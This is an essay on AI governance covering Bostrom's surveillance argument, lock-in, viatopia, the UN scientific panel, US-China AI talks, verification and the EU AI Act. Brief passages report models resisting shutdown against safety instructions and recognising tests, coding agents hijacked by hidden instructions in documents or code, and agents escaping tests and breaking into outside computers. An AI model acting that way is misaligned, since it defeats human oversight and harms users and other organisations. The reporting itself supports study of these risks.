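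Bostrom does not recommend building any of this. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false, and he does not say whether the safety would justify the drawbacks. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its beliefs on everyone. If a world government adopted a bad ideology, no other country would be left to demonstrate a better way. He adds that either one dominant superpower or a legitimate international body could in theory meet the need. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to want certain powers to exist, but it does not help decide who should hold them.

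Bostrom argues that waiting for clear evidence of danger before creating such powers, as liberals usually would, might leave too little time, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a newly published discovery might give only a few days' warning. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism". Designers could reduce the risk by requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone saw the recordings. It is uncertain whether this safeguard would hold against a government determined to remove it.

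### The narrow corridor

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, think AI could produce either too much state power or too little. They borrow the "narrow corridor" from Acemoglu and Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only where a capable state and a capable society keep each other in check. On one side of the corridor is the "despotic Leviathan", a state that dominates society, and on the other is the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights. Governments and private groups keep trying to gain power, so a country stays in the corridor only by continually adjusting its institutions.

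Bullock and colleagues describe three channels through which AGI could push a country out. One is the judgement of individual officials. In 2022 American regulators made Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, a habit it had learned from human drivers. Police rarely punish drivers for this, but software makes every breach visible. If governments monitored people in the same way, they could punish every minor offence, but many laws are tolerable only because nobody enforces them fully. Better software could also make enforcement fairer. The American tax authority audits many poor families partly because their returns are simple enough for a crude program to check. A more capable system could examine the complicated returns of the rich.

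When an order passes through hundreds of officials in a government agency, many people have a chance to question it, leak it or refuse to carry it out. If one AI system does all their work, whoever controls that system can direct the agency without their cooperation.

AI could also change how citizens tell their government what they want. Researchers are experimenting with "digital twins", programs that predict a person's political views and could one day vote on proposals for them. These programs could guide a government in far more detail than an election every few years. But anyone who could tamper with them would gain great power, and people might stop taking part in politics themselves.

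The opposite danger arises if private groups adopt AGI faster than governments do. Criminals could hide their money and identities behind layers of AI agents, and insurgents could organise more easily. Bostrom's easy bomb is an extreme case of this danger, and the surveillance that would prevent it would be extremely despotic. Bullock and colleagues recommend stronger privacy technology, human supervision of automated agencies and early experiments with new institutions. Those measures suit moderate dangers. But if one person in a million could destroy a city, there might be no corridor left, because any state strong enough to stop such people could be too strong for society to restrain.

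### Lock-in

Past tyrannies often weakened because rulers died, successors changed course or officials stopped obeying. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could remove these causes of change. An institution could store a detailed record of its values in many identical copies and correct any errors. It could staff itself with AI systems that do not age, and check their behaviour against the original record. If no outsider could defeat it, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years. They argue that this would be feasible, not that it will happen.

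Goldstein and Salib object that this scenario depends on a "dominant institution" whose military and economic power nobody can contest, and that no such institution has ever existed. They also doubt that a liberal society would create one. Elections, separated powers and individual rights are meant to prevent anyone from gaining that much control, and groups with different values can already make binding deals through contracts and legislation.

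This is a good reply to the idea that liberal societies will fall into lock-in by accident, but it is weaker if they create a dominant institution on purpose. A world authority of the kind Bostrom describes would come close to being the first such institution. People who would reject it in normal times might accept it after losing several cities. The lack of a precedent is also limited reassurance when the technology is new. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 without AGI, and even a national lock-in would be bad for the people living under it.

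Goldstein and Salib add that lock-in may matter less than people think, since markets can give people what they want even if their values never improve. They accept that this is less reassuring if a good life depends on more than satisfying preferences. Their argument also assumes that everyone takes part in efficient markets under democratic government, so it doesn't apply to people living under a permanent dictatorship.

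### The long reflection and viatopia

The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), proposed a different way to avoid permanent mistakes. In a "long reflection", humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what kind of future is worth having. MacAskill thought it could be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems.

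MacAskill has since proposed a broader idea in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He defines viatopia as an intermediate stage in which a society is well placed to reach one of the best futures open to it without yet knowing what that future looks like. He distrusts utopias because past ones look terrible to later generations. He also thinks that solving urgent problems one at a time gives too little guidance on large choices, such as whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safe. A viatopia would have material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, ways to avoid war and a culture in which better arguments win over time. It would keep many futures possible but be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn its structures. Those two aims conflict somewhat, because structures that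 are hard to overturn are a mild form of lock-in.

Readers raised other problems in comments on *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), a footnoted version of the essay. David Mathers asked why people who have been so bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia, and noted that the list does not mention concentrated wealth or power. Wei Dai pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so a society cannot easily arrange for the better ones to win.

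Goldstein and Salib worry that both ideas, though liberal in the abstract, could become illiberal in practice. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year is about 370 times larger after 200 years (they say roughly 360). Even at half a percent a year, it nearly triples. They argue that a society could spend two centuries preparing for such change only by suppressing growth. If the long reflection only means continued public debate, liberal societies have been doing it for centuries.

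One answer is that the long reflection requires people to postpone irreversible actions, some of which can wait while the economy grows. Governments have banned mining in Antarctica under a treaty protocol in force since 1998, for example, though they gave up little by doing so. They would lose much more by giving up advanced AI. MacAskill also says in a footnote that the reflection need not take long, because superintelligent AI could do a great deal of thinking quickly. Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen if such an AI reached conclusions that most people rejected. Forcing people to obey it would be illiberal, and merely letting it argue its case might change little. The second option still seems worthwhile, since advisers can be useful without the power to give orders.

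Liberals can also make a case for more limited restraint. Schmidt's *The Freedom of Future People* argues that people who care about the far future should be liberals, and that liberalism can justify some limits on present freedom to protect the freedom of later generations. It gives climate policy as an example. The same reasoning could plausibly support licences for dangerous biological research, but two centuries without growth would be much harder to justify.

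### A certain 45 percent or a chance of 50

Goldstein and Salib also object to the formal definition of viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. They imagine two strategies. In the first, a small group with good morals seizes power and ends democracy. This has a 20 percent chance of producing a society worth 50 percent of the best feasible future. In the second, liberal institutions continue and are certain to produce a society worth 45 percent.

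If failure is worth nothing, seizing power has an expected value of 10 percent (0.2 × 50), compared with 45 percent for liberalism. But only seizing power could reach the 50 percent threshold for viatopia, so someone who cared above all about reaching it would choose the far worse strategy.

MacAskill's footnotes, written before this objection, partly answer it. He defines an outcome as the whole history of a society, so people can hold that no future brought about by a dictator's seizure of power counts as near-best. On that view, the coup could not lead to viatopia. His definition also describes a good position for a society, which is different from a instruction to maximise the chance of reaching that position above all else. Someone who judges societies by expected value, as he does in the definition, would presumably judge strategies the same way and choose the 45 percent. The objection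 is still a useful warning against treating the threshold as a target.

Goldstein and Salib's method has a similar weakness. They favour whichever institutions are likely to produce the most value, so their conclusion depends on these estimates. If liberalism offered only 5 percent of the best future, the same calculation would favour the coup, valued at 10 percent. The liberal tradition offers a better reason to reject coups: people planning to seize power tend to overestimate both their own morals and their chances of success. A rule against coups protects everyone from that mistake, even when the plotters' calculation looks convincing.

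In the comments on MacAskill's essay, a reader named Simon suggested that competition policy and taxes on harmful side effects might be enough to reach a good future. Ord replied that, according to standard economic theory, ideal markets lead to an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Such an outcome can include one very rich person and billions of poor ones, so reaching a good future would depend heavily on redistribution. Simon agreed. Goldstein and Salib also count on redistribution, and their confidence that governments will provide it is based largely on history.

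### How long liberal adaptation took

Goldstein and Salib point out that liberal institutions have already brought humanity through industrialisation, electrification, the atomic age and the digital revolution. Bullock and colleagues similarly describe how states responded to the unrest caused by industrialisation with social insurance, labour protection and public education. Both accounts are broadly right about the outcome, but reaching it took a long time. Britain industrialised first, and Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771.

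| Year | Reform in Britain | Years after Cromford |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1833 | First government inspectors to enforce limits on child labour in textile mills | 62 |
| 1908 | State pensions for poor people over 70 | 137 |
| 1911 | National insurance against sickness and, in some trades, unemployment | 140 |
| 1918 | Votes for nearly all men and some women | 147 |
| 1928 | Votes for women on the same terms as men | 157 |

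Many people suffered because of the delay. The economic historian Robert Allen calls the early part of this period "Engels' pause", because output per worker rose while real wages stagnated. Edwin Chadwick's 1842 report on sanitary conditions put the average age at death in labouring families at 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. The figures are so low mainly because many children died, but the gap shows how dangerous the new cities were. When workers smashed machines, Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812. Enslaved people in the United States grew much of the cotton for British mills until the 1860s, and could not vote in either country.

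Goldstein and Salib say that the early industrial nations were liberal. Britain had markets, courts and a parliament, but most adults could not vote when factories spread, so democracy was largely a result of adapting to industrialization. The elite conceded it partly from fear of revolt. Bullock and colleagues cite research by van Noort suggesting that factory work made mass protest both more likely and harder to suppress. Gradual disempowerment would remove this pressure, so the industrial precedent is less reassuring for AI. The record also looks better if one counts only the countries where liberalism survived. Germany, for example, was a major industrial power when its democracy collapsed in 1933.

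Today's democracies have universal suffrage, income taxes and welfare offices, which Britain lacked in 1771. They can use their tax and welfare systems quickly. In 2020 the US government began sending pandemic payments to most households within weeks of Congress approving them. Adapting to AI could therefore take far less than a century if it mainly means spending more through existing systems. It would probably take longer if it required new constitutional rules or agreement between rival states.

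The atomic age is the nearest precedent for that kind of agreement. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and states have limited their spread through treaties without a world government. But the superpowers had about 70,000 warheads between them in 1986, and decades of negotiation have removed only part of the danger. Bostrom cites one estimate that the Cold War had a less than 50 percent chance of ending without a nuclear war, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the risk was always very low. The world went through the Cold War only once, so its survival does not show whether the institutions worked well or people were lucky.

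Bostrom suggests starting with narrower controls on the fields that seem most likely to produce a civilisation-destroying technology. For example, governments could limit DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers instead of letting every laboratory buy its own machine. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to monitor the largest data centres and the factories that make advanced chips. These are few and hard to hide, like uranium enrichment plants, so inspectors could watch them without watching everyone. Such controls would stop working if dangerous systems could run on ordinary computers. They would also require rival states to admit inspectors, and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI has no power to carry out inspections.

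## The United Nations panel and the talks between the United States and China

The UN panel consists of 40 experts who review research on AI and report to governments. In August 2025, the General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which created the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, this fulfilled a commitment UN members made in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The United States now opposes the panel and prefers to deal directly with China, its closest rival in AI.

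### Advice without inspection powers

The panel can summarise existing research in an annual report and publish shorter briefs in between. Its work must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a phrase also used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which does a similar job for climate science. The resolution does not let the panel demand data from a company, test an unreleased model or enter a data centre, and it excludes military AI. The Dialogue has no more authority than the panel. Its mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned".

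According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the Assembly adopted the resolution on the panel by consensus in 2025, meaning that no government asked for a vote. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said it had been flexible in the negotiations but still wanted more help building its members' AI capacity. At the same meeting the United States demanded a vote on an unrelated resolution and cast the only vote against it, so it could have done the same with the panel.

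In February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on the 40 panel members recommended by the Secretary-General. The result was 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay voted with the United States, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The American representative registered a "strong objection" and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

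The panel summarises research and cannot regulate anyone, so this is wrong as a description of it, but it makes more sense as a worry about what might follow. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty two years later. In 1997 they added the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for rich countries and which the United States never ratified. A government that expects to reject the eventual rules has some reason to object to the panel at the start.

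Other governments had narrower concerns. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it believed the Russian expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain asked the members to publish rules for how they would use evidence and handle disagreements. Both concerns are reasonable, because the panel has influence only if people believe its findings.

### What the panel reported in July 2026

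The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published on 1 July, concluded that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. In laboratory tests, models have broken their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Some can also recognize a test, which makes a good result harder to trust. Attackers can also turn AI agents against their users. By hiding instructions in documents or code, they got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 percent of attempts.

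The panel said that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results companies choose to share. Medicines and aircraft go through independent assessment, but for AI the public depends mainly on the developers' goodwill. This also makes the panel's own work harder, because outside experts cannot examine a closed model in depth unless the developer agrees, whereas climate scientists can take their own temperature readings.

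Rapid progress worsens what the panel calls an evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting too long. The panel cites research in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months, a three- to eightfold increase between annual reports. In July the panel wrote that if the trend continued, agents would soon do programming tasks that take people days or weeks. By December this was already starting to happen. The panel's first comprehensive report is not due until 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

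The findings on inequality begin with who can build these systems at all.

| | Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 | Notable AI models produced in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 75% | 59 |
| China | 15% | 35 |
| Rest of the world | 10% | 13 |

Private companies produced 91 percent of those models. The panel also reports that 118 countries, most of them poor, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Even many rich governments lack staff who could assess a frontier model. A country that rents its AI from abroad has little say in how it works, and the supplier can threaten to cut off access.

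If income moves from workers to a few companies, the panel expects trouble for countries that mainly tax labour. Taxing those companies is a matter for other negotiations, such as those on a UN tax convention. The panel is much less sure how far income will shift. In conservative forecasts, AI adds less than 1 percent in total to productivity over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold, but wages fall sharply and labour's share of income drops from around 60 percent towards zero once machines do more than about 80 percent of tasks.

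The panel treats a contrast between the United States and Denmark as evidence that institutions matter. Young Americans in occupations exposed to AI have fared worse, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel's conclusion may well be right, but the comparison supports it only weakly, because broader national data could easily miss a loss confined to people starting their careers.

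### What 163 countries discussed in Geneva

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and that the more than 3,000 participants included over 60 ministers. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls the event the first meeting of all UN members dedicated to governing AI.

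The diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia who chaired the meeting identified four areas of "emerging convergence" in their non-binding summary, part of which appears in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One is that AI holds great promise and has wide-ranging implications, a point almost no government would deny. A more substantive one is that gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. The chairs noted calls for more investment in all of these.

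According to IISD, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out four priorities at the meeting: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Red lines are uses or abilities of AI that every state would forbid. Campaigners who met straight after the meeting also wanted red lines and asked for more openness about how the organisers choose the agenda, as described in the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027.

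The Geneva meeting gives some reason to doubt that most UN members want the UN to restrain AI, though people who favor restraint sometimes assume they do. For a government whose hospitals have no working AI in the national language, too little AI is a more immediate problem than too much. The panel describes machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". If a body that included all countries could make binding rules, it might well spend its first years on access to AI and leave limits for later.

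### What the two governments agreed in Washington

The United States and China held separate talks. Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and both governments then published lists of what they had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the AI terms from the White House fact sheet.

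| | Chinese list | White House fact sheet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to AI | Risks and benefits related to SI |
| Next meeting | In November 2026 | By November |
| Emergency contact | A channel for AI incidents | A channel for SI incidents |

The fact sheet and the Chinese list are nearly identical in substance. The obvious difference is the name, since Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. For now the White House seems to mean AI in general. If an American official read the term in the narrower sense researchers use, the agreement would not cover an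 accident with an ordinary AI system.

Neither list includes limits on what anyone may build, inspection rights or penalties. The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

The incident channel may be the most useful item, but Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of particular events, such as an accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation. A similar agreement on AI might cover an AI agent escaping its developer's control, or an automated cyberattack spreading into the other country's networks. Each side would have to admit embarrassing failures to its main rival, which is easier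 to promise before anything has gone wrong.

A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the American defence secretary's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart. A channel that both presidents have endorsed may work better, but neither side has yet had to use it to deliver bad news.

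### The understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific countries. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence with great interest, but without defining it. The content of the guardrails is still unclear.

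The best-known part is an understanding on military decisions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described on American television the next day. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, report that he counted it among the trip's major achievements. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

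This promise goes further than the last such understanding. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither country was planning to hand to a machine. Both have stronger reasons to automate conventional war, where humans can lose battles because they react more slowly than machines. Keeping the new promise would therefore mean giving up a military advantage. But the promise is vague, because Bessent did not define a "major" action. A human can also be involved without having much control, as when an officer approves a hundred targets an hour from a list that software has drawn up.

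The detailed account of the military understanding comes from the American side. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi publicly urged safety coordination and human control of AI in Shenzhen, which makes Bessent's version plausible. But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It is also unclear whether the two governments held the dialogue they had scheduled for November, and a conversation between two presidents is a poor substitute for regular meetings between officials who know the technology.

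Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the new limits among the threats to the improvement in relations. The limits may be good policy for other reasons, but they make it harder to persuade Chinese officials that American proposals for restraint are not meant to keep China behind.

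In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, which is consistent with the American vote against the panel. His government will make promises to a rival that can offer something in return, but it rejects any process in which more than a hundred countries could outvote it.

### China's organisation and Amodei's coalition

Two other plans each begin with one side of this rivalry and try to bring in the rest of the world. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to prevent a few countries and companies from monopolizing AI. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times.

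The organisation's appeal is easy to understand after the complaints in Geneva. Chinese companies also publish many capable models that anyone can download and run. The United Nations panel notes that a country using such a model can keep sensitive data at home and that the producer cannot revoke access, though the producer also cannot prevent misuse. The organisation is less promising as a means of controlling dangerous AI. It emphasises cooperation and access, and the United States is unlikely to accept supervision by a body that its main rival founded and hosts.

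Anthropic's Dario Amodei instead called for a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and withhold them from adversaries. Other countries might join in the long run. He made the proposal in June 2026, alongside proposals for compulsory testing in the United States.

The best argument for this plan rests on the supply chain for advanced AI chips. The panel reports that at several stages of production, a single company holds at least 80 percent of the world market. ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing the chips, TSMC manufactures them, and Nvidia designs most of them. These companies are based in the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States, all democracies. A coalition that controlled these supplies could set conditions for using them without waiting for the whole UN to agree. Its members would also answer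 to voters, an advantage for anyone worried about giving autocrats new powers. The same controls would benefit Anthropic by holding back its Chinese competitors, although that does not make the argument wrong.

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an essay for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) supports Amodei's call for binding regulation but thinks his international plan is too narrow for dangers that cross borders. Ryan argues that managing such dangers requires verification, the ability to see what is happening where the danger is, and legitimacy, which comes from the people who must obey the rules having helped to write them, and that a closed coalition would struggle with both. Developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits members might distribute, although their hospitals and computer networks are among the least protected.

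The objection about verification is hard to answer because Chinese institutions produced about a third of the notable models of 2025, and a coalition without China would have no right to examine any of them. Trying to stop China from building better ones would give it more reason to hide its work. The objection about legitimacy depends on what the coalition does. Democracies can regulate their own companies without anyone's permission, but they would need much more consent to decide which other countries may have advanced chips.

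Ryan proposes that the General Assembly begin work on verifying frontier AI before the next major advance in its abilities, with the most exposed countries helping to set the standards. Eventually, a body broader than any coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This body would be a weaker version of the world authority that Bostrom considers. Ryan does not explain how to bring in the United States, which voted against even a panel that can only write reports.

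### Breadth without power, and power without consent

The 163 delegations in Geneva represented most of humanity but had no authority over the companies that build frontier models. The United States and China together hold 90 percent of the computing power in the largest known clusters and produced almost nine in ten of the notable models of 2025. If both governments imposed a limit, nearly every leading developer would have to obey it.

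About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China and have no say in what the two countries agree. A bad agreement could harm them, as could the lack of one. The two governments might settle on rules that protect their own companies, or restrict systems that could threaten either government while still allowing exports of surveillance software. Most people in China also have no vote that could change their government's position. American voters can remove a president, but AI policy would be only one of many issues they consider.

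An agreement between two states is also easy to leave. The talks in Washington and Shenzhen produced no treaty that a legislature has to ratify, so the next American president could abandon both sets of promises without asking Congress. The UN bodies have a more durable legal basis, partly because they impose so few obligations.

People who work at AI companies have petitioned for an internationally coordinated way to pace AI development. The United Nations panel also thinks that international coordination on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom between companies and countries. Any pause would face the commitment problem, since each company or country would gain from continuing in secret while the others stopped. The UN cannot order a pause. The United States and China could, but they have so far agreed only to talk.

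### What inspectors would have to check

The panel calls AI verification an open problem, but by verification it means checking that a system behaves as intended. An international agreement also needs a way to check that states are keeping their promises. The two tasks overlap only partly, since inspectors could confirm that a company had trained no model above an agreed size without knowing whether its existing models were safe.

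To verify a limit on training, inspectors would begin with the chips. A register could track each advanced chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and satellite images and electricity records would help find large undeclared ones. Nuclear inspections in Iraq show why undeclared sites matter. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while the country worked on a bomb elsewhere. Afterwards, the agency gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them.

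Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing, which is harder. The same data centre can train a new model at night and answer customers' questions during the day. One proposal would have developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so that inspectors can repeat a small sample of the calculations and see whether they match the declared work. Developers and their governments would be afraid of losing the developers' most valuable secrets, so the inspection would have to reveal very little beyond whether a rule had been broken.

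Even a perfect count of computing power would become a worse measure over time, because better methods let developers get the same abilities from fewer chips. Someone would therefore need the authority to lower the limit every year or so. The system would not cover models that developers have already released for download.

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI would be even harder to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it needs an officer's approval to strike, and a software update can remove that requirement within minutes. The two armies might keep tamper-proof records of who approved each strike and when. They would be unlikely to share these during a war, so the records would be more useful for settling disputes afterwards.

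Ryan acknowledges that diplomats have failed to agree on verification before. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without an inspection system, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to draft it, secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years. Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Ryan sensibly concludes that work on verifying AI should start early. However, the United States objected partly because it thought inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats, and AI companies could raise a similar objection.

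The UN would need the consent of the United States and China to inspect their data centres, and either can veto a Security Council resolution requiring inspections. The two powers could inspect each other without the UN, but other countries would then have to trust the results they reported.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests how talks between two powers might be combined with a United Nations process. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union, though Cold War rivals, presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference. In return for forgoing nuclear weapons, countries without them demanded and obtained a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. The IAEA checked that these countries kept their commitment. An AI treaty could similarly offer computing power and access to models in exchange for inspections. But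 the nuclear powers still have their weapons nearly sixty years later, so other governments may want these benefits before they admit any inspectors.

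## The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is the fullest attempt by liberal democracies to govern AI through ordinary legislation. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), proposed it in 2021, and the elected European Parliament and ministers from the member countries amended and adopted it. The law applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market, according to the law firm Cooley. The EU therefore does not need an agreement with the United States or China to regulate companies that sell to its 450 million people.

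### Bans, high-risk uses and general-purpose models

Most of the Act resembles a product-safety law and regulates particular uses of AI. It bans a few uses, such as reading employees' emotions at work or scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover.

High-risk uses, which include hiring, education, credit checks and policing, are legal but come with many duties. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, has to check its data for bias, keep logs and make sure a person can overrule the results. Most other AI, such as spam filters, comes with few duties or none, although companies that offer chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine.

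This scheme does not suit a model that can write poems, rank job applicants and look for security holes in software. During the negotiations, legislators therefore added separate duties for general-purpose models, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers can argue that their model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the stricter duties to models below the threshold.

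A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations needed to train a model by multiplying its number of adjustable values by the number of word fragments in its training data, then by six. By this estimate, training a model with 400 billion values on 15 trillion fragments would take about 3.6 × 10^25 calculations, which is over the threshold, while training one with 70 billion values on the same data would take about 6.3 × 10^24, which is under it.

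The Act's compute threshold is useful because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But compute is only an indirect measure of danger, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. GPT-4 was probably one of the few models above the threshold in 2023. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30.

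### One model's path through the law

An American company that trains the larger of these two models and wants to sell access to it in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It must also write technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and give businesses the information they need to build on the model. Every developer of a general-purpose model also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

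Because the model is above the threshold, the company must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. It has to find out, for instance, whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, and whether the model could escape human control. Most developers follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote to spell out these duties. Under the Code, the company decides in advance which risks it considers unacceptable, and sends the AI Office a report on the model when releasing it. The company does not need the Office's approval to release the model.

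After release, the company must report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

The AI Office can demand documents, test a model, order safety measures and have the model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A company racing to build the most capable model might accept such a fine to stay ahead, but losing access to the European market would probably hurt it more.

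### Five years from proposal to enforcement

| Date | Stage of the AI Act | What AI could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law, with no separate rules for general-purpose models | GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs but often lost the thread |
| December 2023 | Parliament and ministers agree on the main terms | GPT-4 passed many professional exams, but the best systems failed nearly all of SWE-Bench's programming problems |
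| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | By the end of the year the best systems could solve most of SWE-Bench |
| February 2025 | The bans begin | Models worked through hard problems step by step before answering |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | The best models completed about half of programming tasks that take a skilled person two hours |
| August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties | AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers |
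| December 2027 | Rules for most high-risk uses begin | Unknown |

ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the Act was proposed, so legislators had to rewrite the law while the technology was changing. They added rules for general-purpose models before it passed, which counts in favour of the process. Those rules were then law for two years before anyone could enforce them. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes.

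### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The last date in the table was originally August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the "Digital Omnibus", that would delay the high-risk rules. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the delay would depend on when technical standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for the first group of systems. Parliament and the ministers replaced this condition with fixed dates.

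| | Original date | Commission's proposal | Adopted in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | When standards are ready, at latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | When standards are ready, at latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Hidden marks on AI-made content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
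| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent | None | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement against general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change | No change |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the full official title of the omnibus regulation, which describes its purpose as "simplification". The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start.

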